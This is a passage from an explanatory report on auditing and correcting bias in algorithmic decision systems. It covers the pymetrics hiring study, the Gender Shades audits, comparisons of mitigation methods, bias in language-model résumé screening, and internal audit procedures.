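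The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If an employer accepts 90% of one group and 75% of another, the impact ratio is 0.83 and the employer passes, although it rejects members of the second group two and a half times as often.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied the rule to the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. No earlier study had followed real applicants across several employers that used the same vendor's algorithms.

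Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job from those of random players in its database. Applicants who score above 0.5 get a recommendation, and on average 58% did. The researchers treat the others as rejected, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and no employer could read them all. They did not see whom the employers hired.

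Every racial group passed the four-fifths rule across all applications combined, but many positions failed when assessed separately, as they are under American guidelines.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 | 0.8% |
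| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 | 25.9% |

Of the positions with enough data to test, 82 (10.62%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended as often as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320 applications.

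A tenth of positions account for a quarter of applications, probably in part because a significance test detects a gap more easily when there are more applicants. The 82 positions drew about 490 Black applications each, while the other positions tested drew at most about 170. Some of the smaller positions may have had equally large gaps that the test could not confirm.

### How pooling hides bias

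A small invented example shows how a vendor can pass overall and fail in every job.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

z is 4.3 in each job, so chance is a poor explanation for either gap. But the gaps are in opposite directions, so they cancel out when the jobs are combined. Group Y's success in job 2 does not help a member of group Y who wants job 1.

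Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups when no single job has one. Suppose one job has an 80% acceptance rate for every group and another has a 20% rate. If 80 people from group X apply to the first job and 20 to the second, and group Y does the reverse, 68 people from X are accepted and only 32 from Y. The pooled ratio is 0.47, although the two groups have the same acceptance rate at each job.

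The pymetrics result seems to have arisen mostly because a majority of positions with small racial gaps or none diluted a minority with large ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study for general readers, instead explains it with gaps that cancel out, such as a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and seldom for finance jobs. If such large reversals were common, many positions would show adverse impact on White applicants, but only four did. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem, since the average ratio for Black applicants stayed above 0.8 in every named occupational group except architecture and engineering.

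The unit of analysis a regulator chooses can therefore determine the result of an audit. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge a vendor's data from all its clients, and pymetrics would pass under that calculation.

### Chance findings and missing data

Hundreds of significance tests will produce some false alarms. At the usual threshold, about one fair position in twenty would show a significant gap in one direction or the other. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit these false alarms. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups really had equal chances. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no bigger than 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests, and counts only that result and those ranked before it as findings.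 On average, no more than 5% of the findings should be false alarms, which is at most about four of the 82 positions.

Before the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The EEOC can investigate a single employer without correcting for all the others, so the higher figure may matter too.

The correction guards against gaps due purely to chance, but other errors remain. A position whose true ratio is 0.85 may show 0.78 in a particular batch of applicants and count as a failure. The rule also compares each group with whichever group did best, and in a position with few applicants, that group may have done best by luck. Both effects could inflate the count somewhat, but they could hardly produce 82 failing positions for Black applicants and only four for White applicants.

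A bigger uncertainty is that about 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, and applicants could decline to answer. The study left out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race, so it tested fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers expect that they have undercounted the harm, and their count of people affected must be too low if there was any adverse impact among those left out. The percentages could be too high or too low, because employers that refused to collect the data may have had larger or smaller gaps than the others.

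The results are worse for some combinations of race and sex. About half of the Black women who reported their race and sex applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women. Some of the difference comes from the method, because dividing people into smaller groups tends to widen the largest gap. But an audit that examines race and sex only separately cannot detect a model that does badly on Black women in particular.

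### People whom every model rejected

People who applied to several employers through pymetrics did not always get a separate chance with each, because pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Bommasani and colleagues call it "systemic rejection" when a person applies to several positions and is recommended for none of them.

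Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were rejected by all four. If each position had rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8% and decided independently, about 3% would have been rejected by all four (0.418⁴). In a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers found that more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications. The study's headline figure is that 4% of those who applied to ten positions were rejected by all ten, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 21 people.

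It is hard to say how much of this is due to the shared vendor. Some applicants suit fewer jobs than others, and separate human recruiters might also have rejected them repeatedly. The researchers' benchmark was an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, and differences in appeal are what would lead real employers to agree with each other. I would expect little systemic rejection in such data whoever did the screening.

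A simulation estimated how many applications a person would need to avoid being rejected everywhere. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. The least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. The researchers then limited each person to a more realistic set of jobs, those that attracted some of the same applicants. A person now needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Actual applicants submitted an average of 1.24 applications.

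The four-fifths rule does not detect this harm, because a vendor could recommend applicants from every racial group at the same rate for every position and still reject the same individuals each time.

### Three audits of the same company

The 2026 study was at least the third examination of pymetrics' models, and the first two had favourable results. The company's own researchers examined models in use during 2019 and 2020 and reported an average Black–White impact ratio of 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across models. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have fallen below 0.8 despite the favourable average, close to the share the later study found.

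*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a second examination, which pymetrics paid for. Computer scientists from Northeastern University carried it out in the summer of 2020, and four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper. To protect their independence, the auditors had the money paid to the university as a grant, in full before the company saw the findings, and they published the contract. They kept their tests secret from the company and could publish negative findings after giving it 30 days to fix the problem.

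The auditors examined whether the company's software tested each new model against the four-fifths rule before release. They read the source code and seven completed model files, one of them with its data. The code did run the tests, and it did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors then tried to trick the software by acting as a client who supplies misleading training data, for instance by having one employee play the games 50 times under different names. Each time, the software either produced a model that passed the tests or failed to produce a releasable one. However, the software did not prevent a careless data scientist from releasing an untested model. To guard against this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable.

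Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report on the same audit, that the company had passed and that its process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountability done well. The audit deserves that description for its handling of money, secrecy and publication, but its conclusion about the models was too broad.

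| | pymetrics' own researchers | Wilson and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to the company | Employees | Outsiders whom it funded | Outsiders with a data agreement and no company veto |
| Main question | Do models in use avoid adverse impact on average? | Does the software test new models as promised? | Does each position avoid adverse impact? |
| What they could see | The company's applicant data | Source code, seven model files, the data for one | Scores and recommendations for 4.2 million applications |
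| What they left out or could not see | Results position by position | Results for real applicants; combinations such as Black women | How the company built its models; whom employers hired |
| Answer | Yes | Yes | Not in 82 of 772 positions, for Black applicants |

The second and third answers are compatible. Before release, pymetrics tested a model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players with equal numbers from each racial group. Later applicants for a particular job might play the games quite differently from that group, so a model could pass this test and still fail in use. This seems to me the most likely explanation, though neither study tested it. Some clients also asked for changes to the standard process, which the 2020 audit did not cover.

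The company had a further safeguard, a regular check of released models on real applicants, which the audit excluded by agreement. According to the company manual that Wilson and colleagues quote, staff should repeat the adverse-impact test for every combination of position and location, so pymetrics had specified the kind of analysis that later exposed the problem. Neither study reports whether the company ran that check on the 82 positions or what it did about the results.

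### Getting access

Access explains much of the difference between the three audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and academics, whom the organisation does not hire. They argue that every auditor should at least have "black-box" access, meaning they can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs. Vendors can grant this without revealing their code, and auditors can use it before anyone relies on the system. It also gives clearer evidence than past records do, because the auditor knows that any change in the output came from the change in the input. But it does not show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access.

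Bommasani's team had past records and some black-box access, because pymetrics agreed to run the simulation. Under their contract, the company could read the paper 30 days before publication and remove confidential information, but could not change the findings. It could also start fixing any problem and have that noted in the paper. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when the agreement ended in December 2025, so nobody can rerun the analysis from their copy.

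Few vendors are so open. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a survey of public statements by 18 vendors of hiring tests. The statements rarely gave details of the vendors' methods or how they tried to avoid bias. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will make vendors even less willing to share data or ask applicants about race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms. That seems right to me, because a company that cooperates and gets bad publicity is worse off than a competitor that refused, and companies will stop giving access voluntarily if this happens often.

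### Audits that named the vendors

Some auditors can test a product without permission because it is on sale. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing test collections were little use for finding racial bias. In one released by the US government, 80% of the people had lighter skin and only about 4% were darker-skinned women, so a program could misclassify nearly all of those women and still score high overall.

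The researchers therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. The portraits had steady lighting and similar poses, which should have made the task easy. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Here the researchers knew the right answers, at least as far as names, titles and appearance reveal them, so they could measure errors as well as selections.

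They also named the companies: IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii. All three released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies the first audit had not named.

| | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft, Megvii | Up to 34.7% | Down by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, so about 17% at most |
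| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The improvement did not make results worse for other people, since the three companies' overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. This is better evidence of change than the care algorithm provides, because customers could buy the improved versions. The evidence that publicity caused the improvement is good but incomplete. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may also have been improving from a worse starting point. The named companies knew which test they had failed and could get the photographs, so some of the gain could reflect preparation for formal portraits of politicians, with less improvement on blurred images from street cameras.

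Two of the three companies have since given up the product. IBM told Congress in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the feature that guesses gender. The audit's own effect on these decisions is unclear, because by then both companies faced much wider criticism of facial recognition.

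### What outcome data cannot show

Different problems can produce the same impact ratio of 0.7. The employer may have chosen mostly White employees as examples for the model, the games may reward a habit unrelated to the job, or a recruitment drive may have brought in less suitable applicants from one group. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and a company that guesses wrongly may debias a model when the problem was its choice of employees. Experiments can isolate a cause. In the study with fictitious applications, the experimenters assigned the names themselves, so they could attribute differences in response to the names. According to Bommasani and colleagues, about 7% of positions showed discrimination against distinctively Black names. That figure is not directly comparable with pymetrics' 10.62%, which includes gaps from any cause.

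Outcome data also cannot show whether a gap is justified. Under American employment law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but an employer may answer that the test serves a business need. The question is then whether a less discriminatory test would serve that need as well. Bommasani's team had no measure of how good the applicants were, how well the models predicted success at work, or what other models pymetrics could have built. A 2025 executive order has also put this branch of discrimination law under scrutiny, so it is unclear how much an adverse-impact finding will matter in future.

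Equal outcomes don't prove that a system is good either. Given enough applicants, a program that recommended people at random would almost always satisfy the four-fifths rule, but its recommendations would give the employer no useful information. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that fairness audits often assume the tool is competent. Selection rates can also fail to reveal bias. The care algorithm selected Black patients at the higher rate but was still biased against them.

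Harms are hardest to find when they affect people who never reach the decision. Someone who does not see the advertisement, or sees the games and decides not to apply, leaves no outcome to count. The 2026 study removed applications that had no score, and by default pymetrics dropped players with more than two missing games from the data it used to build and test models. The games had settings for colour blindness and dyslexia, but an applicant who needed some other adjustment might have given up halfway. The records of recommendations would not show that applicant as rejected, and the impact ratio would be the same as if they had never applied. Audits by users may reveal such cases.

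## What experiments show about correcting a biased model

Mitigation is any change to a system's data, model, threshold or use meant to reduce bias. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, but nearly all the evidence about them comes from computer experiments on stored records. *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 109 articles from 2011 to 2022. Only one presented a correction that had been applied in clinical practice, seven compared methods with each other, and none was a prospective study, which would have followed patients from the time of the change.

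### Changing the training data

Reweighting makes some training records count for more than others. Amsterdam later used it on a welfare model. The developer counts the records in each combination of group g and label y, and gives each record the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have that combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has it. For example, among 100 people, 60 are in group W and 40 in group N. In W, 20 people (33%) carry the label, such as a past finding of fraud, and in N, 24 (60%) do, so the overall rate is 44%. A labelled person in W gets a weight of 0.60 × 0.44 / 0.20 = 1.32.

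| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, labelled | 20 | 1.32 | 26.4 |
| W, unlabelled | 40 | 0.84 | 33.6 |
| N, labelled | 24 | 0.73 | 17.6 |
| N, unlabelled | 16 | 1.40 | 22.4 |

Both groups now have a labelled rate of 44% (26.4 of 60 and 17.6 of 40). The developer then trains the model as usual, except that a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.40 counts nearly twice as much as a mistake on one with a weight of 0.73.

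A model trained on data with equal rates may still select the groups at different rates, because its other inputs may differ between them. If 33% and 60% were the true base rates, the weighted rates are wrong for both groups, so the model will tend to flag too many people in W and too few in N. Reweighting makes most sense when there is reason to think the labels exaggerate the difference, for instance because investigators looked harder at N.

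### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training optimizes a model for accuracy. Adversarial debiasing adds a second model, the adversary, which is trained to guess each person's group from the main model's predictions. In each round, the software adjusts the main model to make its predictions more accurate and the adversary's guesses less accurate, then adjusts the adversary to guess better. If the adversary eventually guesses no better than chance, the predictions contain no information about group membership that it can use.

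The developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more equality between groups. A simpler method of the same kind illustrates this by minimising the error rate plus λ times the gap between groups. Suppose model A has 15% errors and a gap of 20 points, and model B has 17% errors and a gap of 5 points. With λ at 0.1, A scores 0.170 and B 0.175, so the software picks A. With λ at 0.2, A scores 0.19 and B 0.18, so it picks B. Whoever chooses λ is therefore making a policy decision, even though λ looks like a technical setting.

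### Changing the threshold

The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. To equalise error rates, an analyst tries every threshold on past cases and records the false positive rate and the share of true cases caught for each group. The analyst then looks for a pair of rates that every group can reach.

A model's scores are sometimes more accurate for one group than for another. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 20%, they catch 80% of true cases in group A but only 70% in group B. To get exact equality at that rate, the analyst has to bring A down to 70%. The standard method does this by ignoring the scores of a randomly chosen one in six people in group A and flagging each of them with a probability of 20%. A's catch rate becomes 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%, and its false positive rate stays at 20%. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic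 Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which allowing a difference of five points makes this randomization unnecessary.

| What changes | Who must agree | Whose group someone must know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whoever trains the model | People in the past cases |
| Training objective | Whoever trains the model and can alter the training software | People in the past cases |
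| Threshold | Whoever turns scores into decisions | People in the past cases and every new person |

A great practical advantage of changing thresholds is that a hospital or college can do it without asking its vendor. The last column shows the drawback. Separate cut-offs by race would be disparate treatment, as they would have been with COMPAS, and putting the trait into the model raises the same problem. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that the risk model misjudged risk by race and sex, and that adding both traits would correct it but break fair-lending law. *CAFP* (2026) proposes querying the model twice for each person and averaging the answers, so that nobody needs to know the person's group at the time of the decision.

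Data on race is often missing even for past cases. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024) note in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies* that most health insurers do not collect it. Some methods do without it by treating regions of the data where the model makes many errors as groups, but proxies for race can still influence the result.

### Which change works best

Cruz and Hardt used 11,000 models to test researchers' long-held assumption that separate thresholds were a crude tool and that more sophisticated training would work better. Their main experiments used five American census survey datasets of up to 2.3 million records each, on tasks such as predicting income or employment. For each dataset, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 combinations of learning method and correction, making 1,000 models.

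Cruz and Hardt thought earlier comparisons had been unfair to thresholds. Some had compared a correction built on a strong model with thresholds applied to a weak one, and most had required exact equality from thresholds but only approximate equality from the rival method. To make the comparison fair, Cruz and Hardt reset every corrected model's thresholds for accuracy alone, which they call "unprocessing". This showed how good the underlying scores were. They then took the most accurate model and applied group thresholds at each level of permitted disparity. It matched or beat all the others at every level on every data set. One popular training method also took about ten times as long to run as ordinary training.

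This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The study covered only data in tables, not images or text, and only the goal of equal error rates. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model that already included a fairness correction, so such corrections can still help produce better scores. The study also did not account for legal limits. A lender that may not use race in its decisions cannot use the best-performing method. That may be partly why developers often choose other methods. Among the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 44.8% changed the training and 37.9% changed the data.

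Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, asked who gains and who loses when a biased model is corrected. They applied eight methods to tasks built from five data sets, running each 20 times per task. The table gives average rates of favourable predictions over the 32 tasks that involved a single trait.

| Correction | Disadvantaged group | Favoured group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
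| None | 34.8% | 48.9% | 14.1 |
| Reweighting | 38.5% | 44.6% | 6.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 35.4% | 46.2% | 10.8 |
| Thresholds for equal error rates | 39.2% | 46.5% | 7.3 |

Reweighting significantly raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate in 21 tasks and never lowered it, while adversarial debiasing raised it in 16 and lowered it in 4. Reweighting looks best here partly because the table measures selection rates, which reweighting targets. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on artificial data generated to protect privacy, found that reweighting helped most with gaps in selection rates and little with gaps in error rates. The data sets in Chen's study are also weak. Two of them are COMPAS and German Credit, which covers 1,000 people from the 1970s, and Cruz and Hardt refused to use either because of errors in the data.

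Threshold corrections can also go wrong in ordinary use. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran a widely used threshold tool on eight tasks from seven data sources. When the initial gap in selection rates was above 20 percentage points, the tool narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap was below 5 points, the tool widened it in 3 of 4. For example, one model's gap in predicting who would pass the bar exam fell from 35 points to 3, while a gap in farm lending grew from 0.9 points to 3.1.

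Most of the failures at the high end were measurement failures. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the tool's results for these eight people largely determined the reported gap. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, 13 of the 14 cases improved. The last failure came from choosing thresholds on the records used to train the model. When thresholds were chosen on fresh records, the gap in that case fell from 23.5 points to 0.7 instead of rising to 36.3. The advice to leave small gaps alone rests on only four cases, but checking each group's size and using fresh records are easy precautions for anyone to take.

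### When equality makes people worse off

A gap can close because the worse-off group gains or because everyone else loses. Critics call it "levelling down" when the gap closes by making one group worse off without helping the other. The lottery described above is a pure case of this, because group A loses ten points of accuracy in catching true cases and group B gains nothing.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that one correction narrowed the gap between women and men but made the system overlook more struggling students in both groups. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, where software predicts which students will fail to finish so that advisers can contact them. Because colleges usually buy such software and cannot alter it, the researchers built their own model and tested six corrections that left it unchanged. One correction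 cut the difference between women and men in the share predicted to succeed from 10.8 points to 4.9 by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling students whom the system overlooked rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men.

Narla's loan data show the same pattern, but with a burden, a prediction of default, instead of a benefit. Before correction, the model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from under 4%. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of the increase may have come from the way the tool weighed errors differently, an effect Narla did not separate from the fairness correction.

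Earlier studies of image and text models had found levelling down, but in Chen's data selections usually shifted from the favoured group to the disadvantaged one. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of trials, and the favoured group's fell in 52%. Chen and colleagues then applied their best-performing method to the disadvantaged group only, and that group gained without any loss to the favoured group. Accuracy was about the same as when the method was applied to everyone, and the overall selection rate was about one percentage point higher. This is attractive where an organisation can offer a few more loans or interviews, but if the number of places is fixed, anyone who gains a place takes it from someone else. Applying a correction to only one group also invites a claim of disparate treatment.

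### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer can train many models and choose among them, which avoids using the protected trait in decisions. Two models with the same overall accuracy may make mistakes about different people, and so select different shares of each group. In American disparate-impact cases, a plaintiff can overcome a company's defence of business need by producing an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity between groups.

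In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a simple search for a less discriminatory model. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of its training data, picked the version with the smallest gap between groups on a second set of records, and measured that version on a third set. On census income data, the gap for decision trees fell by 4.5 points with no significant loss of accuracy. For random forests, which combine many such trees, the gap fell by 1 point and accuracy rose by 1.2. For logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points and accuracy fell by 1.9. On German Credit, the search produced no measurable improvement, probably because the dataset is small and the original gap was tiny. The German Credit result is a reason for caution about the claim in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*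 (2024) that with some effort a developer can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model.

A company can always train another model in search of a less discriminatory one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop. After each model, the developer multiplies the smallest gap between groups found so far by an upper limit on the chance that another model would have a smaller gap. If the smallest gap is 10 points and that chance is at most 2%, one more model will reduce the gap by at most 0.2 points on average. The developer stops when this reduction is too small to justify another round of training, and can show the calculation to a court.

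In experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, the gap often varied by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional model narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a point. Training cost about $0.00004 per model. Real lenders have far more than the 3,000 records used in these experiments, so each model would cost more to train and the models would probably differ less.

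Some lenders already do this on a large scale. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the best. Methods varied widely between firms, and participants complained that regulators had never specified how to test. Whatever the method, this kind of search compares models that predict the same target, so it would not have corrected the care algorithm's main fault, which was that it predicted spending.

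### Language models that screen applicants

An employer who asks a general-purpose language model to judge résumés cannot reweight its training data. The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that such instructions seemed to remove bias in simple tests but failed when the prompt included details a real employer would add: the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% depending on race or sex. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the figures may not hold for newer ones, but unrealistic tests can miss bias in any model.

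Asking the model to explain its decision is no more dependable. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle cultural clues. Average bias tended to rise when the models had to give reasons, but some models became less biased, and no test found a statistically significant shift in a consistent direction.

The 2025 researchers had more success when they changed the model's internal processing. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare activations for examples that differ in race or sex to find a direction in those numbers that tracks the trait, then neutralise it so that the activations no longer vary along it. This reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all, with little loss of performance. The directions came from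 a simple artificial data set, but the correction also worked in the realistic scenarios. An employer who rents a closed model cannot make this change, because it requires access to the model's internals.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a related experiment that suggests why prompts fail. Researchers found a direction in the models' activations that tracks how expert a person seems, and shifted activations along it while the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job. Hiring rates changed in every model. The researchers concluded that behavioural tests often underestimate the distinctions a model encodes. If so, a prompt may suppress a bias in one setting without removing it, and a new job description can bring it back. All of these experiments simulated hiring, and none followed real applicants to an interview.

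### Why a correction can fail after launch

A threshold that equalises two groups this year may not next year, if different people apply or the vendor retrains the model. Narla proposes a monitor that adds up how far the gap between groups exceeds 11 points at each check and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 16 points would trigger the alarm at the third check. In a simulation, the monitor flagged five corrected models within eight checks of the start of a decline. It also flagged nine others almost immediately, because their corrections had never brought the gap below 10 points. Narla wrote the decline into the simulation, so it shows that the alarm works but not how often real systems need it.

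Faulty labels are harder to notice, because the usual checks rely on the same labels. If police arrest one group more readily, a developer who equalises error rates against arrest records has equalised errors in predicting arrests rather than offences. Narla cites work by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured against data from a hiring experiment. Outcome data collected after launch are also incomplete. Laufer and colleagues point out that lenders and employers never learn how the people they refused would have done.

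A correction may also hurt people whose outcomes nobody checked. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing bias on one trait increased it on another. In the Ontario study, two methods as implemented treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One method raised the rate for international students to 96%, and the share of struggling international students who went unnoticed rose from 56% to 77%. When the researchers set the other method to favor whichever group had the lower predicted success rate, the gap narrowed.

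The test data included only 42 students with another or unrecorded gender. After one correction, the model missed 10 of the 24 struggling students in this group instead of 7, a difference too small to tell harm from chance. Ferrara suggests stating the smallest disparity that an audit could have detected for each group. A college would then know that finding no disparity among 42 students is very weak evidence that none exists.

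### Changing or ending the use

These methods cannot fix some faults. McConvey and colleagues point out that a high risk of dropping out is a poor guide to who needs help, and that little evidence shows that contacting flagged students keeps them enrolled. One of their six corrections made the flag rates of different groups nearly equal, but only by flagging about half of all students, when advisers could handle between 8% and 25%. A college in that position could hire more advisers, let students ask for help themselves, or stop scoring individuals. McConvey and colleagues cite research on Wisconsin public schools in which predictions from community-level data were as good as those from data on individual pupils. A school system could use such predictions to decide which schools get money, without ranking any child.

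The buyer can make these changes without the vendor's cooperation, and can stop using a system without data on anyone's race. Advisers will still choose whom to call after that, perhaps calling whoever comes to mind. Unless the college records those choices, nobody can measure whether they are fairer than the software's.

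## What studies inside organisations show about their own checks

An outside auditor can publish evidence of bias, but usually only the organisation that builds or runs a system can change it. Researchers and policy groups have therefore urged organisations to look for bias themselves, preferably before launch. Most of the research on how this works in practice draws on interviews, surveys and workshops with employees.

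### Questions to answer before building

Brookings recommends that organisations write a "bias impact statement" for a planned system. It answers questions such as what the system will decide, whom it will affect most, whether the training data is diverse and reliable, how the organisation will detect bias, how large a gap the organisation will correct and what it will do if harm looks likely. Decisions about housing, jobs, credit, criminal justice and health care need the most caution, since these areas already have legal protections.

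Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which personal loan applicants will fail to repay. It records applicants' age and sex but not their ethnicity. In its statement, the bank might promise not to launch the model if the rate of wrongful refusals is more than three percentage points higher for women than for men. It would also have to admit that it cannot detect bias by ethnicity. Discovering this early helps because the bank still has time to ask applicants for their ethnicity or find another source of data.

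Brookings also recommends that a cross-functional team of, for example, engineers, lawyers and marketing staff write the statement, because each notices things the others miss. It suggests regular audits, a more diverse workforce and an advisory council of civil society groups. These recommendations are informed opinion that draws on two roundtables with 40 experts. Brookings did not test whether such statements reduce bias, nor did it specify who in the bank could reject one.

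### An internal audit from start to finish

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out a more detailed procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. A dedicated team of employees audits a product in five stages while their colleagues are still developing it. The bank's audit might go as follows.

| Stage | What happens to the loan model | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
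| Scoping | Auditors ask why the bank wants the model and whom it could harm. An ethics review board records its views. | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors interview the engineers and learn that one input is months of unbroken employment. They start a list of possible failures. | Map of the people and components involved, interview notes |
| Artifact collection | Auditors check that the engineers have described the data and the model. | Audit checklist, datasheet, model card |
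| Testing | Auditors find that, among past borrowers who repaid, the model would have refused 10% of men and 16% of women. | Test results, chart of risks |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers agree to retrain the model without the employment input. It would now refuse 11% of the men and 13% of the women. | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report |

The list of possible failures follows a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. The auditors estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, then test the most serious ones first. The bank's list might include refusing a reliable borrower who has recently taken parental leave.

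A datasheet describes where the data came from and whom it covers. A model card describes what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. Someone must also check these documents. In one example, Raji and colleagues seem to have swapped two figures when they described a well-known collection of celebrity photographs as 85.8% darker-skinned. Most of the people in it are lighter-skinned. An auditor who only confirmed that a datasheet existed would miss such an error.

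At the end, the auditors present their findings to the product team and the company's leaders, who can review the mitigation plan before deciding whether to launch. Raji and colleagues write that an audit can inform a decision to abandon a product, but they do not give auditors the power to block it. The head of lending at the bank could therefore approve the first version of the model despite the six-point gap. The design history file, which collects all the documents, would show that she knew about the gap, but only her colleagues could read the file unless the bank published it or a regulator demanded it.

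Raji and colleagues also do not specify how close to equal the results must be. They note that engineers will want a threshold and that safety engineers usually have one. Because the bank set its three-point limit before anyone knew the results, a six-point gap is harder to explain away. The test still covers only past borrowers and leaves out everyone the bank turned away.

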